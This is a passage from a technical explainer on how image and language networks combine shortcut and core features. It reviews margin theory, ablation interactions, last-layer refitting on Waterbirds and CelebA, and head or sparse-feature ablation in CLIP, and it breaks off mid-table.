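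The linear classifier with the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1 can use both the shortcut and the core feature. If the shortcut has a weight of 0.6, the core feature has to supply a margin of only 0.4 on majority examples, but 1.6 on minority examples. Relying on the shortcut can still make the weights smaller overall, because small weights are enough to fit the few minority examples.

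Let ‖w_min‖ be the size of the smallest core weights that fit the minority examples alone, and ‖w_all‖ the size of the smallest that fit all the examples. The shortcut's weight is then at least 1 − 2√(‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖). If ‖w_min‖ is 4% of ‖w_all‖, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.6, compared with a required margin of 1. The theorem is for linear classifiers, so it is only a plausible explanation for deep networks.

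### When the core evidence is noisy

So far the core feature has determined the label perfectly, and the shortcut has helped only because the network's confidence in the core feature was limited. If the core feature is unreliable, even an ideal predictor should use the shortcut. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) prove in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* that it should add the evidence from the two cues, provided the cues are independent given the label. This means that among pictures with the same label, knowing one cue doesn't help predict the other.

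The reason is Bayes' rule. Each cue multiplies the odds of a label by a factor that depends on how much more often the cue occurs with that label. If the cues are independent given the label, the factors multiply, so their logarithms add:

log-odds given both cues = log-odds given the core + log-odds given the shortcut − log-odds before seeing either.

The last term keeps the label's starting odds from being counted twice, since each cue's log-odds already include them. It is zero when the two labels are equally common.

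Suppose shape gives the right answer 75% of the time and colour 90% of the time. Their log-odds are log 3 ≈ 1.10 and log 9 ≈ 2.20. When they agree, the log-odds add up to 3.30, so the shared answer has a 96% probability of being right. When they disagree, the log-odds favour colour's answer by 1.10, which gives it a 75% probability of being right. The combined predictor always gives colour's answer, so adding shape improves its confidence estimates but not its accuracy.

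Adding the log-odds from the two mechanisms can improve accuracy when the quality of the core evidence varies. For example, a bird's shape might give the right answer 99% of the time for the half of the birds that are clear, but 60% of the time for the half that are blurred. Judging by shape alone then gives 79.5% accuracy, and judging by a 90% reliable background gives 90%. The sum reaches 94.5% because the larger log-odds decide the answer, which means shape for clear birds (4.60 against 2.20) and background for blurred ones (0.41 against 2.20). On minority examples, where the background is misleading, the sum gets all the blurred birds wrong and scores 49.5%, against 79.5% for shape alone. The best predictor on average can therefore do badly on a minority group without any fault in its training.

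This kind of failure comes from the shortcut's outdated weight rather than from addition, since the same rule works once the weight is updated. Eastwood and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a 75% reliable core cue and a shortcut that agreed with the label in most training examples but only 10% of test examples. A model trained in the ordinary way scored 9.9% on the test data. Their method, which re-estimates the shortcut's log-odds from unlabelled test data using the core cue as a guide, scored 89.2%.

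If the cues are not independent given the label, adding their log-odds can be wrong. If colour repeated the errors of a 75% reliable shape cue, the sum would give 90% confidence in answers that are right 75% of the time. In a more extreme case, the cues are two coin flips and the label is their exclusive-or, so neither cue alone carries any information about the label, but together they determine it. Milder violations may do little harm. Eastwood and colleagues' method still scored 88.6% on a second artificial dataset that breaks the independence condition, and they leave open which weaker condition explains this.

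### A test on bird pictures

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether a real image network adds the evidence from a bird to the evidence from its background. For each test picture in the Waterbirds dataset, they compared the logit for the full picture with the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. The sum of the two partial logits closely approximated the full one. They call this logit additivity and conclude that the network processes the two features almost independently and adds them in its last layer.

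This is the most direct evidence for the additive model outside small artificial networks. But it is a scatter plot for one type of network on one dataset, and pictures of birds without backgrounds are unlike anything in the training data. It also tests only the network's outputs, not its internal parts. The logits would add up even if a single neuron responded to both the bird and the background, as long as it added the two responses.

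### Where addition fails

Mechanisms can also combine non-additively. One may gate the other, meaning it controls whether the other has any influence. For example, a network might use the background only when it detects no clear bird. The mechanisms may be layered, so that one feeds into the other, or they may share some of their parts.

An experimenter can test whether the mechanisms add by ablating each one separately and then both together. If they add, ablating both lowers the margin by the sum of the separate drops. The difference between the joint drop and that sum is called the interaction. The next table assumes a core mechanism worth 3 points and a shortcut worth 1, and gives the margin on a majority example, then on a minority example.

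| Arrangement | Intact | Core ablated | Shortcut ablated | Both ablated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 4, 2 | 1, −1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Core gates the shortcut off | 3, 3 | 1, −1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | +1, −1 |
| Shortcut feeds the core | 4, 2 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −3, −3 |
| Each ablation also removes half of the other mechanism | 4, 2 | 0.5, −0.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0, 0 | −2, −1 |

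Under gating, ablating the shortcut alone changes nothing, but the same is true if the core mechanism has replaced the shortcut. Ablating the core mechanism distinguishes the two cases, because a gated shortcut then takes over, while a network without a shortcut performs at chance. The interaction is negative both when the shortcut feeds the core mechanism and when the two share parts. A shortcut that feeds the core mechanism still works at full strength after the core mechanism is ablated, whereas if the two share parts, ablating either one damages the other.

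The test has to use logits, because probabilities can make additive mechanisms look as if they interact. In the first row, the intact network gives the right label on a majority example a probability of 98%. This falls to 73% without the core mechanism, 95% without the shortcut and 50% without either. The drops from removing each mechanism separately add up to about 28 points, but removing both lowers the probability by 48 points, even though their contributions to the logits add exactly.

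Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe similar arrangements as logic gates in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. With an adder, removing either input reduces the output. With an OR gate, one input is enough, so only removing both has an effect. With an AND gate, removing one input has the same effect as removing both. They find that OR gates typically link backup routes for the same function, while AND gates often connect different functions that are both necessary.

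They also propose identifying the gates by activation patching. Noising finds all the inputs of AND gates and adders, and denoising finds all the inputs of OR gates and adders, so a connection that both methods find belongs to an adder. This works only if the two methods are equally sensitive. Otherwise, some adders look like AND or OR gates.

### Interactions in real networks

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured a strong interaction between attention heads in GPT-2-small, an early language model. In their task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to supply the name Mary. Ablating the three heads that mainly supply the name changes the margin by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. This shows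 how far from additive the effects in a real network can be, although these heads all do the same job and so aren't an example of a shortcut beside a core feature.

Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring single parts of an intact network may fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a part that does nothing. To find the backups, they ablate each part once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and look for parts whose ablation has a larger effect when the main heads are gone. The same comparison would reveal a shortcut that the core mechanism gates off.

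Interactions can also be negative. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) cites an earlier experiment on a model of cell biology. For all 20 pairs of features from the same biological pathway, the joint effect on later features was smaller than the sum of the separate effects, with a median ratio of 0.74, as one would expect if the features' effects overlapped.

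An interaction doesn't always reveal how the two ablated mechanisms relate to each other, because the rest of the network can change in response to the ablations. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) ablated two neurons central to a verdict of the language model Mistral-7B. Eight of nine units that had opposed the verdict then supported it, compared with four when only the more influential neuron was ablated. Transformers also rescale their activations between layers, so removing one contribution can enlarge the others even if the mechanisms are otherwise independent.

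An experimenter needs to know how much interaction to expect between unrelated parts of the same network. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared joint and separate ablations of three pairs, each an attention head and a feed-forward layer, in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The pairs were picked arbitrarily from within subnetworks found by pruning, and all three had an interaction too large to ignore. A modest interaction between a shortcut and a core mechanism is therefore weak evidence of a special link between them, unless it clearly exceeds the interaction between randomly chosen parts of similar size and importance.

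## Does a vision model that follows the shortcut also contain the core feature?

A vision model can get many minority pictures wrong and still contain a good representation of the core feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson showed this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) by replacing only the last layer of trained networks. Later work has confirmed the result on the usual benchmarks. It has also found that much of the core feature can come from earlier training on other pictures, and that a near-perfect shortcut or unreliable labels can leave the core feature poorly learned.

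### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues start with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and train it as usual on the biased pictures. They then discard its last layer, run a separate set of pictures through the remaining layers, and store the 2,048 numbers those layers output for each picture. This set has the same number of pictures from each group, so the background no longer predicts the bird. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the labels from the stored numbers and use it as the new last layer.

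For Waterbirds, the balanced set has only about 500 pictures, far fewer than the number of features, so the regression could easily give weight to irrelevant ones. To prevent this, the researchers add a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. They also repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the results. The penalty raises worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9%.

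| | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: average | CelebA: worst group | CelebA: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original last layer | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Refitted last layer | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

Training the new layer does not change the frozen layers, so they must already have contained the information that it uses. The balanced pictures alone could not have taught a network to recognise birds, since worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 35.6% when the researchers used them to train every layer from scratch. Average accuracy falls after the new layer is trained because the average weights each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut is usually right.

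Another test kept the original last layer and instead replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained with an agreement rate of 95% had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test pictures, but 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained on balanced data scored only one point higher on the grey pictures, at 94.7%. Even a network trained without minority examples, which scored 38.4% on ordinary test pictures, reached 94% on grey. We would expect these results if the network adds evidence from the bird and the background, since the bird evidence is strong enough when no background conflicts with it.

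The same thing happened when the researchers swapped the roles of the two features. Networks trained to label the background, with the bird as the shortcut, scored 77.4% on their worst group with the birds present and 93.1% with them removed.

More recent experiments by Hill and colleagues support the claim that biased training does little damage to the features on these benchmarks. The experiments varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, separately for the original training and for the refit. The refit helped only when its data were better balanced than the training data, and Hill and colleagues attribute the method's success mainly to better group balance. After the refit, worst-group accuracy was close to that of a network trained entirely on data with the refit's balance, so features from heavily biased data were about as useful as features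 from balanced data.

In neural collapse, the features of all training examples with the same label shrink towards a single point. Hill and colleagues did not see this within the usual length of training, or even after three times as long. They had expected it to explain why a refit on new pictures might help. The majority groups would dominate the point, but the features of the new pictures would not have collapsed.

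### What the network knew before it saw the biased data

Almost all of these networks started from ImageNet weights, so the core feature may have been present before the biased training. To separate the effects of pretraining and biased training, Kirichenko and colleagues left out one or the other, then refit the last layer on balanced data as before.

| Starting weights | Trained on the biased data? | Waterbirds: worst group after refit | CelebA: worst group after refit |
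|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Yes | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet | No | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Random | Yes | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, most of the decodable bird information comes from ImageNet pretraining. Training on the biased pictures adds about four points, and a network without pretraining ends up barely above chance. This makes it more likely that the separate bird and background neurons Qiu and colleagues counted in a Waterbirds model also came from pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that 4,800 pictures are too few to learn good features from scratch, so the small dataset may explain the untrained network's poor result as much as the shortcut does.

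On CelebA, by contrast, a network with random starting weights does almost as well as a pretrained one, so it must have learned to detect hair colour from the biased data. However, gender is a weaker shortcut in CelebA than it looks. Women with hair that isn't blond make up 44% of the training pictures, blond women 14%, other men 41% and blond men 1%. A classifier that called every woman blond and every man not blond would be right only 55% of the time. Gender predicts hair colour very well for men but poorly for women, so the network has to learn hair colour to classify the women. CelebA therefore shows that a core feature can develop alongside a shortcut, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the shortcut works for nearly everyone.

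Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, made the comparison with larger networks, applying balanced refits to 236 networks across Waterbirds, CelebA, satellite images and chest X-rays. A ConvNeXt Large, a convolutional network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet, reached 94% on the worst Waterbirds group without training on Waterbirds, and 94.3% with it. That version of ImageNet includes many of the same bird species as categories. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of how well a method learns features. On the other datasets, training on the target data improved every network they tried.

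### Better features or better weights

After both kinds of training, a network's ordinary accuracy is a good predictor of how much of the core feature a refit can recover. Izmailov and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship between the two on every dataset except the X-rays. The type of network mattered less than its accuracy, and they saw no qualitative difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers.

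Methods designed to resist shortcuts mostly improved the last layer. Group DRO, for example, trains a network to reduce its loss on the worst group rather than its average loss. On Waterbirds, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.6%, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. After a balanced refit, the ordinary network scored 91.1% and the group DRO network 90%. Across all the datasets, none of these methods beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after the refit.

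Weight decay had a similar effect. On CelebA, networks trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy before the refit and the highest afterwards. So strong weight decay made the last layer rely less on gender without improving the representation of hair colour.

The shortcut also remained decodable. On Waterbirds, training on the target data did not consistently change how well Izmailov and colleagues' linear probes recovered the background. On CelebA, gender became harder to decode in many of the networks as they learned hair colour. This suggests that these networks partly suppressed the shortcut, although gender still influenced the answers enough to cause the low accuracy on blond men.

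### When the shortcut is almost perfect

Pretraining and minority examples both help a network acquire the core feature. To see what happens without either, Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from random weights on Domino images. The top half of each image showed a 0 or 1 as the shortcut. The bottom half showed the core feature, for which they used cars and trucks, handwritten 7s and 9s, or coats and dresses.

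At agreement rates of 95% and 99%, a balanced refit recovered the core feature almost as well as training on the core feature alone. At 100%, every network scored zero on its worst group before the refit. Refitting still gave high accuracy on the digits and clothes, but much lower accuracy on the cars and trucks.

High accuracy after a refit doesn't necessarily mean the network learned the core feature, because general-purpose features may be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training networks only on the 0s and 1s, then refitting the last layer to classify the bottom half. These networks had not needed the core feature in training, yet they scored 92.5% on the digits, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles. At an agreement rate of 100%, the original networks clearly beat these scores only on the digits, where they reached 99%. For clothes and vehicles, there is no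 sign that the network learned anything specific about the core feature.

Another image dataset, ColorMNIST, has five classes of handwritten digits, each associated with a colour. The networks are again small and start from random weights.

| Agreement rate | Worst group before refit | Worst group after refit |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 77.3% |

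A network trained without the colour correlation scores 94.5%, so decoding gets noticeably worse only when the shortcut is nearly perfect. The last two rows are close, which suggests that very rare counterexamples add little. Some of the 77.3% may also reflect general-purpose features, as with the clothes.

Pretrained networks did much better when counterexamples were missing. On Waterbirds, the refit raised the accuracy of a network trained without any minority pictures from 31.9% to 89.9%. On CelebA, it raised accuracy from 21.7% to 89.0%, but the training set lacked only the blond men, so the network could still learn hair colour from the women.

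In some earlier experiments, the core feature was hard to find. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on pictures of coloured, textured shapes and compared what linear classifiers could decode before and after training. Even an untrained network carried considerable information about colour, texture and shape. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, training favoured colour. Shape remained decodable, but less so in some layers than before training. Two features can therefore both be decodable even when training mainly develops one and sometimes weakens the other.

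Their results for harder features are less favourable to coexistence. They gave a five-layer network 32 bits, half carrying an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract and half carrying a hard one that requires an exclusive-or. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network already relied more on the easy one when it matched only 80% of the time. The easy feature was decodable even when it was useless for predicting the label, but the hard one was reliably decodable only when the network used it. More powerful, nonlinear classifiers did little better. The individual bits behind the hard feature could still be decoded with around 80% accuracy, so the network had kept them without combining them into the feature.

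The result probably differs from the one for bird pictures because a network has to learn an exclusive-or during training, whereas pretrained networks already contain features for birds. Hermann and Lampinen also used only 256 training examples, while Qiu and colleagues, whose networks did learn a hard core feature, used fresh examples throughout training. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves a theorem about a small convolutional network in which the core feature barely grows from its starting value while the shortcut develops quickly.

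### When the labels are noisy

In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label without error, which favours the core feature. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, studied what happens when the core feature is a less reliable guide. In their model, the label equals the core signal plus noise with variance η_c², and the shortcut equals the label plus noise with variance η_s². If a network puts a weight α on the core signal and 1 − α on the shortcut, its average squared error is α²η_c² + (1 − α)²η_s². The error is smallest at

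α = η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²).

Suppose the core noise has four times the variance of the shortcut noise, so that α = 0.2. In the simplest case, the network has a single hidden feature, which mixes 0.2 of the core signal with 0.8 of the shortcut. A refit can only rescale this mixture. Multiplying it by 5 restores the core signal to full strength, but also gives the shortcut, which is pure noise in the new data, a weight of 4. If the core noise instead has a quarter of the shortcut noise's variance, α is 0.8, and restoring the core signal gives the shortcut a weight of only 0.25.

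Ye and colleagues prove related results for linear networks with more hidden features. If the core noise is smaller than the shortcut noise, the error after the refit is eventually at most 1 + η_c²/η_s² times the best possible error. If the core noise is larger, the error can be far above the best possible.

Experiments on pretrained image networks flipped some of the labels and measured accuracy on correctly labelled pictures. With clean labels, training on the biased Waterbirds pictures raised worst-group accuracy after the refit by 1.8 points compared with using the ImageNet features alone. With 10% label noise, the same training lowered it by 5.5 points. Training became harmful at 6% noise, just above the 5% error rate of predicting the label from the background. On Domino images, the effect ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12. On CelebA, there was still a small gain at 10%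 noise.

Training on biased data can damage a core feature that the network already had. Ye and colleagues reduced the damage by freezing a compressed copy of the pretrained features and training the rest of the network alongside it. On Waterbirds with 10% label noise, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 87.6% for ordinary training followed by a refit.

### Does a refit remove the shortcut?

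A refit can make the core feature more influential without eliminating the shortcut. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) looked for remnants of the shortcut in a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. Nearly half of the benign training pictures show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant ones do. To test the network on malignant lesions with patches, they pasted patches into malignant pictures.

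| Group | Before refit | After refit |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The refit improved accuracy on the group where it had been lowest, but it made the network much less accurate on benign lesions without a patch. Le and colleagues also examined individual neurons with activation maps, which highlight the regions of a picture that a neuron responds to. Some neurons responded only to the lesion. Others responded to the patch or other irrelevant regions, and the refit gave many of these zero weight. But it kept some neurons that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one.

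These mixed neurons are the best evidence for the objection, because the accuracies have another plausible explanation. Before the refit, pasting a patch onto a malignant lesion barely changed accuracy (65.0% against 64.4%). A network that treated patches as a sign of a benign lesion should have done much worse. Benign pictures also outnumbered malignant ones by more than seven to one in training, while the refit used equal numbers. Much of the change in accuracy may therefore come from the network answering "malignant" more often, which helps on malignant lesions and hurts on benign ones.

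After the refit, a patch improved accuracy on both kinds of lesion. A single patch signal could not do this, because it would favour one answer over the other. The new layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, which would be a new shortcut. Le and colleagues warn against generalising from this dataset and note that activation maps may be inaccurate.

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) object more generally in *NeuronTune* that deep networks entangle core and spurious features so thoroughly that their neurons are inherently hard to sort into two groups. In their linear model, refitting the last layer strengthens the core feature but leaves the weight on the shortcut unchanged. Their theorem assumes that every neuron responds about equally strongly to both features. Qiu and colleagues instead found that mostly separate neurons responded to the two features, and that the weight on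 the shortcut fell almost to zero. Which account fits a given network depends on how much its neurons mix the features, and the skin-lesion network seems to lie in between.

Refitting the last layer may also recover only part of what training the whole network would produce. ImageNet models tend to classify pictures by texture rather than shape. When the two conflict, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted its last layer on pictures with altered textures, which raised this to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%.

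Part of such a shortfall may come from the linear layer rather than the features. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) notes that if accuracy doesn't recover when inputs are masked after training, a different final layer might still be able to extract the information. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, describe how a penalty on large weights biases a linear classifier toward directions in which the features vary a lot, because a small weight there has a large effect on the score. If a shortcut has 25 times the variance of the core feature, using it to the same extent incurs 1/25 of the penalty.

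Whitening removes this preference by transforming the features so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally. Holstege and colleagues found that it made linear classifiers more robust on standard benchmarks, without using information about which pictures belonged to a minority group. It could also improve refits on balanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues had rescaled each feature separately, which leaves the features correlated. Their refits may therefore have underestimated how much of the core feature the networks contained.

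## What happens when the shortcut's parts are removed from a vision model?

Refitting the last layer changes how strongly each feature counts but leaves the features in place. Several research groups have instead disabled the parts of a vision model that seem to carry the shortcut and measured how accuracy changed on each group of pictures. On Waterbirds, accuracy on minority examples usually rises, as expected if the bird and the background contribute evidence in parallel. But the background generally still has some influence, and accuracy on majority examples often falls.

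### CLIP's answer as a sum over heads

Most of these experiments use CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. It has one encoder that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. CLIP can classify birds without further training. The text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a waterbird" and a similar phrase for landbirds into vectors, and the model picks the phrase whose vector is closer to the image's. Its reliance on backgrounds therefore comes from its original training data, where the agreement rate is unknown, and not from the Waterbirds training set.

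Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, trace CLIP's answers to individual attention heads. In the vision transformers they study, each layer adds its output to a running total, and an attention layer's output is itself a sum over its heads. The final image vector is a linear function of the total, so it equals

z = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H + r,

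where c_h is the contribution of head h and r is everything else. If t_w and t_l are the text vectors for "waterbird" and "landbird", scaled to the same length, the margin in favour of "waterbird" is proportional to

⟨c₁, t_w − t_l⟩ + … + ⟨c_H, t_w − t_l⟩ + ⟨r, t_w − t_l⟩.

Each head therefore adds its own term to the margin. The transformer also rescales the total just before the end, but Gandelsman and colleagues hold the scale fixed at its value from the intact run.

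This additivity follows from the architecture. It differs from Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that the effects of birds and backgrounds on the logits add, because a head that responds to both cues contributes a single term.

The terms also cover only direct effects. A head's output feeds into later layers too, and removing its term from the final sum doesn't change what those layers receive. This kind of ablation can therefore reveal evidence that adds in parallel, but it would not show whether the heads that recognise birds rely on background information from earlier heads.

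Most of the direct effect comes from the last four attention layers, which contain 64 heads in the mid-sized model, ViT-L. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all of ViT-L's feed-forward layers with their averages, its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 74.1%.

To find out what each head responds to, they used a language model to write 3,498 short image descriptions and encoded them as text vectors. For each head, their algorithm picks the description whose vector direction captures the most variation in the head's output across images. It then removes that direction from the outputs and from the other description vectors, and repeats. The top descriptions for one head are an arch, a triangle and an oval, while those for another are a city park, a home interior, a subway station, a street scene and boating on a lake. For many heads, the top descriptions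 have no common theme.

### Removing the location heads

Gandelsman and colleagues read the descriptions, marked the heads that dealt with places, and replaced those heads' direct contributions with their averages. The table gives accuracy on each Waterbirds group before and after this replacement, for three sizes of CLIP. The last column is the background gap, which is the mean accuracy of the two majority groups minus that of the two minority groups.

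| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (smallest) | 86.1 → 80.5 | 63.5 → 81.6 | 45.6 → 57.5 | 96.1 → 94.3 | 36.6 → 17.9 |
| ViT-L | 93.1 → 92.1 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 37.0 → 18.2 |
| ViT-H (largest) | 69.8 → 62.3 | 37.2 → 43.3 | 71.0 → 87.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 | 29.0 → 14.6 |

In all three models, accuracy rose for both minority groups and fell for waterbirds on water, as parallel coexistence predicts. Overall accuracy rose by 7 to 11 points because the test set contains as many minority as majority pictures.

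The background gap fell by about half in each model, so the location heads account for only part of the background's influence. The rest may come from heads without a clear theme, or from background information that earlier layers already passed to the remaining heads.

Some of the remaining errors have little to do with the background. After the ablation, ViT-H recognised only 43% of waterbirds on land and 62% on water, compared with 88% and 98% of landbirds on the two backgrounds. The model tends to predict "landbird" on either background, and removing background evidence can't correct that. Its worst-group accuracy rose by only 6 points, even though its accuracy for landbirds on water rose by 17.

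As a control, Gandelsman and colleagues ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result. In ViT-L, this raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 57.7%, while ablating the location heads raised it to 72.9%. Reporting the best of five inflates the control's accuracy, and a random set may include some location heads. Even so, since ablating random heads can raise accuracy by ten points in this model, a gain of that size or smaller is weak evidence that the ablated heads are the shortcut's parts.

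### Locating the heads from the model's errors

Labelling heads by hand depends on the reader's judgement. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, instead use CLIP's mistakes to locate the heads. For each picture, they calculate each head's direct contribution to one label over the other and note which head contributes most. They then compare the minority pictures that CLIP gets wrong with those it gets right. They classify the heads that stand out among the errors as shortcut heads and those that stand out among the successes as bird heads.

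They replace the output of the shortcut heads with its average and strengthen the bird heads. For the second change, a language model lists visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds, and each difference becomes a direction u in CLIP's text space. Adding u⟨z, u⟩/⟨u, u⟩ to a head's output z doubles the component of z along u. The table shows the worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with each change alone and with both.

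| | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Shortcut heads ablated | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| Bird heads strengthened | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| Both changes | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Both changes, random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% |

Ablation alone gains 7 to 13 points and also raises average accuracy by about 3. Strengthening the bird heads gains considerably more, and ablation then adds less than two points in the larger models. Most of the improvement therefore comes from adding bird evidence rather than removing background evidence. If the two kinds of evidence add together, both changes should widen the margins on minority examples.

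In ViT-L, the method identifies only one shortcut head. Ablating it gives 51.8%, whereas ablating the hand-labelled heads gave 61.8% when Yeo and colleagues reran that approach on the same model. The single head evidently accounts for only part of the shortcut. The rerun gained 17 points, compared with 25 in the original experiment, so the size of the effect depends on the set-up.

The choice of heads matters a lot on Waterbirds, where changing random heads greatly reduced accuracy on the worst group. It matters less in a second test, in which CLIP names people's occupations and gender is the shortcut. For the ten most affected occupations, ViT-B's accuracy for men and women differed by 74 points. Ablating the located heads reduced this difference to 44 points, but applying both changes to random heads reduced it to 31. The order was the same in the larger models. A smaller difference is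 not always an improvement, because accuracy may have fallen for both genders.

Yeo and colleagues also separate heads that represent the background from heads that associate it with a kind of bird. When they changed the task to naming the background, a different head contributed most. Ablating the heads identified using this new task damaged background recognition much more than ablating the original shortcut heads did. Ablating the original heads also did little harm when CLIP had to name the bird and the background together.

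If this distinction is real, a model could lose its background mechanism and still represent the scenery well. But the association heads may just respond to both birds and backgrounds, and the captions and heatmaps that Yeo and colleagues examined show elements of both. For gender, they found no separate heads for the cue and the association.

### Vision transformers other than CLIP

Many vision models have no text encoder, so their heads' outputs can't be compared directly with descriptions. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) learn a linear map from the output of each part of such a model to CLIP's space. They keep the maps close to rotations so that, for example, a part whose output varies mainly with shape still does so after mapping.

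They also scored the parts instead of labelling them. A part's score for "location" is the correlation between its output and the whole model's output along directions such as "beach", "forest" and "city". For the test on Waterbirds, they first rebuilt the dataset to exclude background photographs that already contained birds. They then ablated the ten parts most associated with location but not with birds, again removing only direct contributions.

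| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B) | 92.0 → 81.4 | 50.7 → 74.6 | 53.4 → 74.4 | 94.8 → 85.7 | 41.4 → 9.1 |
| DINO | 98.5 → 94.4 | 80.0 → 91.1 | 83.2 → 94.3 | 98.2 → 95.6 | 16.8 → 2.3 |
| DeiT | 98.5 → 97.1 | 73.3 → 81.5 | 78.7 → 88.6 | 99.1 → 98.0 | 22.8 → 12.5 |
| MaxViT | 95.9 → 94.2 | 79.6 → 81.4 | 77.7 → 83.2 | 97.0 → 96.1 | 17.8 → 12.9 |
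| Swin | 98.9 → 98.9 | 83.4 → 87.1 | 89.3 → 92.3 | 99.4 → 99.4 | 12.8 → 9.5 |
| DINOv2 | 99.4 → 98.9 | 96.7 → 98.1 | 97.1 → 97.8 | 100 → 99.7 | 2.8 → 1.4 |

Removal worked most cleanly in DINO, a model trained on ImageNet pictures without their labels. Its gap almost disappeared, and its majority groups lost only 3 to 4 points. Most of CLIP's gap also disappeared, but its majority groups lost 9 to 11 points.

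The majority pictures lost accuracy because the background cue no longer helped classify them, so the loss doesn't show that the ablation damaged bird recognition. Without background evidence, a waterbird should be equally easy to recognise on water and on land, so accuracy on the two backgrounds should converge between their original values. In CLIP, accuracy fell from 92% to 81% on water and rose from 51% to 75% on land.

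Removing ten parts made much less difference in Swin and MaxViT. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that single parts of these larger models respond only weakly to any one property, although several together can represent it well. They also divided these models into more parts, 134 for Swin and 156 for MaxViT, compared with 65 for DINO and DeiT. Ten parts were therefore a smaller share of the model, which might explain some of the difference.

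### Sparse features

If one head or neuron responds to several properties, ablating it removes more than the shortcut. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate those properties. It is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations as a weighted sum of learned directions, called features, with only a few active at a time. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 49,152 features on the 768-dimensional activations of a small CLIP model. They set selected features to zero while the model was running, so the input to later layers changed too.

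To select features for a shortcut, they compared each feature's average activation on training pictures with and without the cue. They took the features whose average was higher with the cue by at least a threshold, which they tuned on validation pictures under two conditions. The strict condition maximised overall and worst-group accuracy together, while the relaxed one allowed accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to 4%.

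On Waterbirds, the unmodified model had an overall accuracy of 68.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 22.4%. The CelebA task was to classify gender, with blond hair as the shortcut, which reverses the more common task of predicting hair colour. There, the unmodified model had an overall accuracy of 92.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 77.8%. The table gives the best worst-group accuracy that any of the autoencoders achieved at each layer.

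| Layer | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
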